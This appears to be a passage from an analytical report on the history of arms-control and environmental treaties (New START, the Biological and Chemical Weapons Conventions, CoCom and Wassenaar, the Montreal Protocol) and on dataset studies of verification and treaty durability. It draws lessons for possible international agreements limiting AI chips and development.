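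A limit that requires no cuts at first could get around the problem. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who notes that China would be unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. All three countries could promise to stay below that number. China could easily agree because the limit would barely restrict its forces, but without inspections the promise would do little to reassure the others.

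### Why agreements ended and why others lasted

| Commitment | How it ended | Was there cheating? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew | Yes, but the treaty survived it | New missile threats, new technology, a new president |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew | Washington said so, Moscow denied it | Chinese missiles outside the treaty |
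| New START inspections, 2011–2020 | They stopped in the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them | Washington called the refusal a violation | The war in Ukraine |
| New START limits, 2011–2026 | The treaty reached its end date | Both sides said they had kept to the limits | China's build-up, Russian weapons outside the treaty |
| North Korea's NPT membership, 1985–2003 | North Korea withdrew | Inspectors found evidence of it | No punishment that other states were willing to carry out |

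Secret cheating alone did not end any of the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that a treaty can survive a violation of little military value when both sides still want the treaty. In most of the other cases, a government openly decided that an agreement no longer suited it, often because of a country the agreement did not cover. Better inspection could have helped with the dispute over the INF missile, but it would not have slowed China's build-up.

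Changes of leader matter, though less than one might expect. The ABM, INF and New START treaties went through 14 changes of American president between them, and 3 of those brought in the president who ended a treaty or let it lapse. At that rate of about one in five, a treaty would have an even chance of surviving three changes. The true risk is probably lower, because the calculation includes only treaties that have ended. The risk was much higher for the nuclear deal that Iran made with the United States and five other powers in 2015. Trump abandoned his predecessor's deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

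Several agreements have proved durable. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about three decades and outlived the Soviet Union, one of their two signatories. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force after 63 years, and Baker reports no clear case of a violation. Restraint under New START also held until the treaty expired, as far as the two governments' statements show. In the repeated games above, restraint breaks down when players know which round is last. The two countries had known New START's final date for five years, but a few extra warheads would have gained them little, and a visible build-up could have set off the arms race that both hoped to avoid.

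The NPT is the strongest counter-example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's protection. Still, almost every country without nuclear weapons joined, and North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal.

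## Biological weapons, chemical weapons, export controls and the ozone layer

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private firms run most of the world's laboratories, chemical plants and refrigerator factories. An agreement that limits what these firms make or sell has to involve them as well as states, as an agreement on AI would. The four international arrangements covered here differ in who checks compliance, what happens to violators and what the firms stood to lose.

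### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union objected at first but changed its position in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection when they negotiated the final text.

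The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but members may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful work such as making vaccines. The same fermentation tank can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

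The Biological Weapons Convention was fairly easy to reach because it required little of the two main parties. The United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union faced almost no risk that inspectors would catch it cheating, so it would comply only if it saw nothing to gain by cheating.

The Soviet leadership evidently did see something to gain. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, it approved a huge expansion of its own programme. According to Leitenberg, the programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts Biopreparat's staff at more than 50,000 and reports that it prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles, but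 Leitenberg found no evidence of such missile warheads. The bombers that would have carried the weapons could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States.

Other countries had reason to suspect the Soviet Union. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. No foreign inspector had the right to check. Proof came only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

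American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. He had opened Soviet missile bases to American inspectors, so success with one kind of weapon did not carry over to another. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to American and British visits to military laboratories. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. An American compliance report still accused Russia of running an offensive programme, according to The Washington Times (2025).

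It is unclear whether anything could have persuaded Moscow to comply. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research, and a double agent kept reporting a secret American programme for more than a year after the 1969 announcement. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, notes that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped. If so, American deception helped destroy the trust that a stag hunt requires. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception made no difference to the Soviet decision.

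### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

After the Soviet programme came to light, BWC members tried to add a way to verify compliance, which the treaty lacked. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under a Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth. According to NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, his 2001 compromise text would have required states to declare the facilities they could most easily divert to weapons, with procedures to clear up doubts about them. Inspectors could have visited some sites.

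On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that a US review had found 37 problems. Mahley argued that visits could expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories, yet would have "almost no chance" of finding anything useful in a country that was cheating, because it could work at undeclared sites. He was describing the worst case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off.

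Inspectors have difficulty identifying laboratories that make biological weapons. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 declared laboratories, two of which make weapons. If inspectors have a 90% chance of suspecting each guilty laboratory and a 5% chance of suspecting each innocent one, they will suspect about 52 laboratories on average, and about 50 of those will be innocent.

The United States was the only country at the talks not to support the protocol. Some members wanted to adopt it anyway, but Tóth saw little point in continuing without one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to NTI. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, claimed that the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Others argue that the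 talks were heading for deadlock regardless, because several states were holding out for concessions that the United States and its allies could not accept.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have still not agreed on inspections. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's complaint procedures to accuse the United States and Ukraine of violations. The consultation was inconclusive, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022), and the Security Council declined to investigate. In December 2025 members could not even agree on rules of procedure for their annual meeting, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). A working group has verification back on its agenda and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. The group had five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological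 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspectors and willing companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has most of what the BWC lacks. It bans chemical weapons, requires members to destroy any they own, and created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The OPCW checks compliance in three ways:

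- Members declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The strictest rules cover chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as nerve agents.
- Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, including commercial factories, and watch the destruction of weapons.
- Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

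Challenge inspections would address the problem of undeclared sites, which Mahley raised about biological weapons. But no government requested one in the treaty's first quarter-century. A state that did might have to reveal how it knew where to look, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

Chemical companies helped make the treaty work. They had little interest in selling nerve agents and were keen not to be associated with them. Industry representatives advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections, and the final rules let plants cover equipment that would reveal trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, American manufacturers lobbied in favour, warning that they could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The American drug industry, by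 contrast, had more valuable secrets to protect and was wary of the biological protocol.

Eight states declared chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW (2023). Both countries missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012 by years, mainly because burning or neutralising nerve agents safely is slow and expensive. Other countries helped to pay, and Germany contributed more than €350 million, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. The treaty's other members probably found the delay easier to tolerate because inspectors could confirm that the stocks kept shrinking.

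### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria's membership in the OPCW tested how the organisation could respond to a member that lied. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, brokered a deal under which Syria joined the CWC and gave up its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed.

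Inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and the OPCW said in 2023 that it still could not consider the declaration accurate, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Chemical attacks also continued. The inspectors had largely done their job, but the OPCW can only suspend a member's rights or refer it to the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria with its veto. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, which had little effect on a government fighting for its survival. American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not produce an honest declaration either.

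The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 changed Syria's policy. In May 2026 an OPCW team working with the new government found undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The next month Syria added a production site, two storage sites and munitions to its declaration. The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July. It did so by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Russia still says it has "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

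The inspectors' persistence mattered because their long record of unanswered questions gave the new government more to work from. But the earlier partial success also depended on the threat of force. Assad gave up 1,300 tonnes when he expected an attack and kept the rest once he judged that he could. In 2023 the United States listed Russia, Iran and Myanmar as suspects alongside Syria, and four countries, including Israel and North Korea, remained outside the treaty, according to The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023).

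### Export controls: suppliers against everyone else

In an export-control group, sellers cooperate to the detriment of buyers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception.

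The members all wanted to keep advanced technology from Moscow, but each also had companies that wanted to sell it there. Suppose selling a banned machine would earn a company $10 million and cost each of ten allies, including the company's country, $3 million in extra defence spending. The company's country would gain a net $7 million, while the alliance would lose a net $20 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and each member has to police its own firms.

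CoCom's best-known failure followed this pattern. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, with control equipment from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The export papers described simpler machines. American officials said the machines actually sold helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers, though Soviet submarines had probably begun to get quieter before then. An employee of a Japanese trading company informed CoCom in 1985, but the scandal became public only in 1987. CoCom had no penalties of its own, so enforcement relied on the buying power of one member, the United States, whose Congress closed the American market to Toshiba Machine for three years.

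CoCom shut down in 1994, when its members no longer had a common opponent. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, and its rules are weaker because its purpose changed. Wassenaar members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and tell each other about some of their sales and refusals. Each member decides what to license, and none can veto another's sale, so enforcement varies by country.

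Members must also agree unanimously on every change to the lists. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this veto to impede updates since its invasion of Ukraine. The other members cannot expel Russia, because there is no expulsion procedure and any decision would need consensus. They have instead coordinated new controls outside the group, as the United States has also done with AI chips. The arrangement could therefore survive for decades while its lists fall further behind the technology they are supposed to cover.

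Countries on the outside tend to see such groups as cartels. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India its most powerful supercomputers. India responded by building its own, and completed the first in 1991. (It joined Wassenaar in 2017.) Controls can delay a country, but they also give it a reason to stop depending on its suppliers, which leaves those suppliers with less influence later.

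Resentment of supplier groups has also hurt the BWC. Several states in the protocol talks saw the Australia Group, whose members coordinate exports of chemical and biological materials, as discriminatory. They wanted the protocol to guarantee access to technology, and Mahley complained that they were using the talks to undermine export controls. NTI found that transfer controls were still among the most contested subjects at the August 2026 session.

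### The Montreal Protocol: cheating that did not pay

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

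The incentives were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits to the country, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted and about $3.6 trillion if all did. On these figures, making the cuts was the best policy for the United States whatever other countries did, so this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and the United States was hardly cooperating in the strict sense.

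Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was developing replacements and could expect to sell them at higher prices if governments restricted CFCs. The companies best placed to block the agreement therefore stood to profit from it. In 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Poorer countries had more reason to stay out, because cheap refrigeration was just beginning to spread there. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. It also barred members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that refused to join. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying outside and loses $10 million in trade for every tenth of its export market that belongs to the protocol. Joining pays once more than half of that market has joined, so each new member makes joining more attractive for the next. In 1990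 the richer members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching from CFCs, and it has since paid out several billion dollars. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and today every UN member belongs.

Governments also planned from the start to revise the limits. Scientific and technical panels review the evidence at least every four years. Members can speed up the phase-out of a listed gas by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, so no single country can block a change the way Russia has at Wassenaar. In 1990 they turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Adding new gases still requires each country to ratify an amendment. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

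The protocol has no inspectors. Governments report what they produce, import and export, and monitoring stations measure the gases in the atmosphere directly, which can expose false reports. Members had reported that they stopped making CFC-11 by 2010. But in 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, because somebody was producing it in secret. Investigators from a campaign group found Chinese foam factories that admitted using it because it was cheaper. The following year, measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that 40% to 60% of the increase came from eastern China.

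China's government denied that the problem was as large as the measurements implied, but it raided factories, destroyed illegal stocks and expanded its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions had dropped almost to their earlier level. The violators were firms, and the government had little to gain by defending them. If the government itself had wanted the gas, publishing the measurements might not have been enough to stop the emissions.

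Detection was also slow, with about six years between the start of the increase and the first published report. Scientists could not locate the rest of the emissions because too few stations were close enough. That was tolerable because the ozone layer takes decades to recover and no country could use six years of cheap foam to dominate the others. In Gan's model of an AI pause, however, a cheat needs 12 months or less to become dominant.

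### What went with durability

| Regime | Who checks | What a violator faces | Private interests | Serious test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | A complaint that a veto can stop | Biotechnology firms feared for their secrets | Soviet programme | Defectors exposed it, and Russia never fully opened up |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | Loss of rights, or a referral that a veto can stop | Chemical firms helped | Syria | Partial disarmament, then hidden weapons until the government fell |
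| CoCom and Wassenaar | Each member's own officials | Nothing from the group itself | Exporters lost sales | Toshiba, then Russian obstruction | American penalties, then controls outside the group |
| Montreal Protocol | National reports and the atmosphere | Publicity, and trade limits if it leaves | Makers of substitutes gained | Illegal CFC-11 | Emissions fell within about two years of exposure |

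All the regimes except CoCom still exist, including the BWC, which Moscow violated for the treaty's first 17 years. For Moscow, the BWC was close to what Levy and colleagues call a dead letter. A treaty's survival is therefore a poor measure of restraint, and the size of its membership is not much better. The BWC has 187 members and the CWC has 193, but only the CWC has inspectors.

Restraint lasted best where cheating brought little advantage, outsiders could detect it without the cheat's help, and important companies gained from compliance. The Montreal Protocol met all three conditions and could also tighten its rules without unanimity. Inspection alone was less effective; in Syria it produced good evidence, but states could not agree on a response. A powerful state's willingness to act helped in several cases, as when the United States made threats in 2013 or closed its market to Toshiba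 Machine, but it also made enforcement depend on that state's priorities.

Four cases cannot show which of these features caused the results. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four regimes cover at most four of them. The features also tend to occur together, perhaps because governments accept strong checks mainly where they have little wish to cheat. Verification would then be more a sign of easy cooperation than a cause of it. An undetected violation would also make a weak regime look strong.

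Russia offers a slightly better comparison, because it belongs to both weapons conventions. It declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and Russia kept its military biological laboratories closed to outsiders. This difference suggests that inspection may matter, but Russia also received foreign money to destroy its chemical stocks and had little military use for them. The US State Department says Russia also kept an undeclared chemical programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

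## Patterns across many arms-control agreements

Four regimes are too few to show which features make restraint last, but a dataset allows comparisons across many agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, released such a dataset in June 2024 and expanded it a year later, according to the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. It now covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. The dataset records who joined each agreement, which weapons and facilities the agreement limits, and which "verified compliance mechanisms" it contains, such as a right to inspect a factory.

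In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre invited about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students to spend two days analysing the data. More than 20 teams took part, according to the centre's *AMC Data* page, and several published short articles afterwards. Their results are preliminary, and because the teams used the same data, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

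### How rarely rivals agree

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The number is smaller if cooperation means restraint that each rival could abandon.

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" and blame the trade-off between transparency and security. They point out that militaries consumed about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, mostly without agreed limits. Most arms-control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. They suspect the number rose because satellites and electronic eavesdropping let states check more limits without inspectors.

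The evidence for the trade-off comes from case studies, not from a count of all the rivalries in which states could have agreed and didn't. Without that count, the claim that agreements are rare is hard to interpret. If each rivalry lasted 20 years and had a 5% chance of producing an agreement each year, agreements would look rare in any single year, yet about 64% of rivalries would produce at least one.

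Failed negotiations are also easy to miss, because they leave no treaty to put in a database. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* partly fixes this by including agreements that states have proposed since 1945, whether or not they took effect. It would still leave out rivals that never proposed an agreement.

These figures are evidence against the claim that cooperation arises easily. They don't show whether rivals seldom try to cooperate or try and fail. The difference matters for AI because more diplomacy would help only if rivals seldom try.

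### The rise and fall of verified agreements

Many of the agreements that states did reach contain no way to check compliance. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted the 128 agreements into four levels:

- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
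- Consultation: members can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows.
- No oversight at all.

Nearly 40% fall into the last group, the largest of the four. (That is 40% of agreements, not of weapons, since a treaty about one small border zone counts as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

Tefera and colleagues count 17 new verified agreements in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Other teams counted 31 or 33 verified agreements among the 128. If all the teams used the same coding, more than half of the verified agreements date from the 1990s.

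Tefera and colleagues define "verified" agreements by the presence of an independent body, but their examples include the SALT, INF and START agreements, under which the superpowers checked each other. The figure of zero verified agreements in the 2000s is also doubtful, because the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its five members to accept IAEA inspections, which would seem to qualify.

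Inspections have continued even as new agreements have declined. Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Some of the decline in new agreements may reflect how much the treaties of the 1990s already covered.

Still, a drop from 17 to none or one is too large to be a coding accident. Tefera and colleagues think that the moment of mutual trust and vulnerability that made verification possible has passed. Vaynman argues nearly the opposite, that doubt makes agreements possible. Political upheaval in a rival state, such as a change of leader, makes its intentions harder to read. A state that was sure its rival would cheat then has some reason to risk an agreement, provided it can inspect.

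For example, an agreement might be worth 2 to a state if its rival complies and -3 if the rival cheats. Inspections might lower the state's payoff by 0.3 but reduce the loss from cheating to 1.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of an agreement without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.4 | Agree without inspections |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.2 | Agree with inspections |
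| 90% | −2.5 | −1.0 | No agreement |

A state will sign a heavily inspected agreement when its estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat falls from 90% to 50%. Vaynman calls this "risking". She also describes "hedging", in which states that used to trust each other become less sure and turn an informal understanding into a written agreement with light monitoring.

The INF Treaty fits her account fairly well. In September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had noted that a scandal and a lost midterm election had weakened Reagan. The 1990s are less useful for choosing between the explanations, because the Soviet collapse brought upheaval and better relations at the same time.

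If Vaynman is right, upheaval could help rivals reach an agreement on AI even when the moment looks unpromising. But the next upheaval could convince one of them that the other will cheat, so the agreement may not last.

### Whether more dangerous weapons get stronger checks

In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues tested whether governments insist on the strictest inspections for the most dangerous weapons. They gave 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100, based on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections are automatic or can be delayed or refused by the inspected state has a weight of 1.5, as does the number of phases of a weapon's life that the checks cover. The inspectors' independence and the rules on satellites and other national intelligence have lower weights.

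The weights can change which treaty scores higher. This example uses two invented treaties and assumes that the two lighter variables have a weight of 1.0 and that the total is a weighted average. In the first treaty, two rivals inspect each other closely. It gets 0.6 out of 1 on each of the four heavier variables and 0 on the other two, for a total of 47 out of 100. In the second, an international body has weaker access. It gets 0.4 on each of the four heavier variables, 1 for independence and 0 for intelligence rules, for a total of 42. With equal weights, the second treaty scores higher, 43 to 40. Miars and colleagues therefore built an interactive version that lets users set their own weights.

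With the original weights, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. Some individual scores fit this pattern poorly.

| Agreement | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Cuts American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | Limits American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | Bans American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
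| Iran nuclear deal | Limits Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Lets members fly over one another's territory to observe their forces | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Keeps Antarctica free of military activity | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Biological weapons are among the most dangerous ever made, yet the Biological Weapons Convention scores only about a third as high as START I for verification. Open Skies, which limits no weapon, scores above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons. Miars and colleagues conclude that politics explains these outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. The highest scores mostly belong to agreements between two equal rivals, each of which could demand thorough inspections of the other. Treaties with many members have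 weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

The average difference is also imprecise because there are only 31 agreements. If scores within each group typically vary by about 15 points and the groups are similar in size, the true gap could be from 3 to 25 points.

The ranking raises a more basic doubt about what the score measures. The Biological Weapons Convention scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, even though the convention has no inspectors and the treaty lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time. The scores also describe agreements as written. New START gets 56.84 although inspections under it stopped nearly six years before it expired.

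### Rivals inspecting each other, and international inspectors

Two states with an arms-control agreement usually inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined the database's 99 verified mechanisms and found that the parties themselves do the checking in 58 of the 61 in bilateral agreements. In agreements with more members, international bodies do it in almost half the cases. It would be impractical for a hundred states to all inspect one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

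Leklem and Maheshwari report that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate of states that inspect each other. Their examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the 337 facilities that monitor the world for nuclear tests. They take this as a model for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing, backed up by site visits.

The ratio depends on very few cases, since international bodies account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. If 7 of those 21 used remote monitoring and 3 of the other 78 did, the ratio would be 8.7. Two more cases among the 78 would reduce it to 5.2. The IAEA also inspects on behalf of several treaties, so the same cameras may count more than once. Rivals monitor each other remotely too, but mostly with their own equipment, such as satellites, which the figure presumably leaves out. They have used satellites this way for decades, and all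 ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance come from bilateral agreements.

International bodies also hold 9 of the 13 rights to carry out a challenge inspection, but this count doesn't show whether anyone uses those rights. Nobody used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections in its first 25 years.

*Who Watches the Watchers* describes a separate coding of the 128 agreements, which found the same trade-off between inspection and membership. Agreements between two states provided for more inspection, and agreements among many states provided for more consultation. States' power to challenge inspectors' findings also lagged behind the inspectors' access and the burden of compliance. The essay argues that such lopsided arrangements do not last, and cites India's rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. But the treaty has lasted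 more than half a century, and India never joined it, so India's case shows instead that an unequal treaty can fail to attract a state.

### Signing without ratifying

A state that signs an agreement is usually not bound by it until it ratifies it, often through a vote in its legislature. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, looked for features that might explain why some states sign but do not ratify. In their data, 28% of signatories had not ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27% had not ratified the Outer Space Treaty, and 25% had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales.

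Sánchez García and colleagues found no significant link between this gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of rules for settling disputes, or whether an agreement had two members or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had a slightly smaller gap. They suggest that domestic politics matters more, though they base this on individual cases and earlier research. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to be ratified.

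Governments may still care about inspections despite this result. Those that object most strongly may refuse to sign, or may insist on weaker inspections before signing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Neither response would appear as a failure to ratify. The numbers are also uncertain, since the database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while United Nations records show 25.

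### How long agreements last

Quantitative evidence on how long agreements last is more limited than evidence on how they are designed. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long different kinds of American international agreements survive, on all subjects. Treaties that went through the Senate lasted longer than executive agreements, which a president can conclude without it. Nyarko argues that winning the Senate's consent takes political effort, so a president who seeks it is more committed. The Senate vote may therefore make American commitments harder to obtain but more durable. Part of the difference could also arise because presidents send the Senate agreements they already expect to last.

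Studies like Nyarko's use survival analysis, a method that accounts for agreements still in force. Leaving those out can make agreements seem much less durable than they are. Suppose states signed ten treaties 30 years ago. Four ended after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and six are still in force. The four that ended lasted 12.5 years on average, but a typical treaty in the group has lasted at least 30.

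Researchers also have to decide what counts as a broken agreement. START I expired in 2009, and New START replaced it little more than a year later. New START expired in 2026, and nothing replaced it. Counting expired treaties would treat these two cases alike, while counting withdrawals would miss both, along with the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it never left. Withdrawal may also be something a treaty was designed to allow. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) notes that negotiators often include exit clauses because legislatures want them and because security conditions may change.

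An agreement's survival can also overstate how much it restrains its members. The United States and Britain agreed in 1817 to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. That agreement is still in force, but the two countries have long been allies and the limits rarely matter.

Tefera and colleagues treat the lack of oversight in so many agreements as a sign of fragility, but they do not compare how long agreements with and without verification lasted. Even that comparison could mislead, because states adopt verification where it is feasible. In a hypothetical set of 100 agreements, 50 cover easy subjects and 90% of them survive, while 50 cover hard subjects and 40% of them survive. If states added verification to 40 of the easy agreements and 10 of the hard ones, and it had no effect, 80% of the verified agreements would still survive, compared with 50% of the others.

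These datasets offer little evidence for or against the claim that agreements break easily, because the 2026 analyses count rules and memberships, not violations. A better test would compare similar agreements with and without inspections, record why each one ended, and separate those that came under serious strain from those that never did.

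## How far AI resembles the technologies that treaties have limited

The most successful arms-control treaties have mostly limited things that outsiders could count, such as missile silos, warships and tonnes of nerve agent. The thousands of specialised chips that developers use to train the most advanced AI systems can also be counted. The resulting software is much harder to count because anyone who has it can copy it. Treaty history is therefore a better guide to limits on chips than to limits on software.

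### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. To find them, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University searched academic databases and the web, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up references. The works address four problems:

- Early development. The philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the wartime American bomb programme. He concludes that rivals would stay close behind even a heavily guarded AI project, so its developers could not leave safety research until the end.
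- Security strategy. Some authors adapt nuclear deterrence, as in the proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction". Others want governments to control advanced chips as they control uranium.
- International agreements. Many authors consider an AI version of the IAEA, though most also stress the limits of that model.
- Domestic safety rules. Nuclear regulators make operators show that risks stay below a set level, and some authors would ask the same of AI developers.

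Hatz argues that analogies between very different technologies can still be useful. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of failures to avoid. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous atomic work to an international body. Even a poor analogy can help, because negotiators who learn that inspectors cannot measure software the way they measure uranium know to look for something else to measure.

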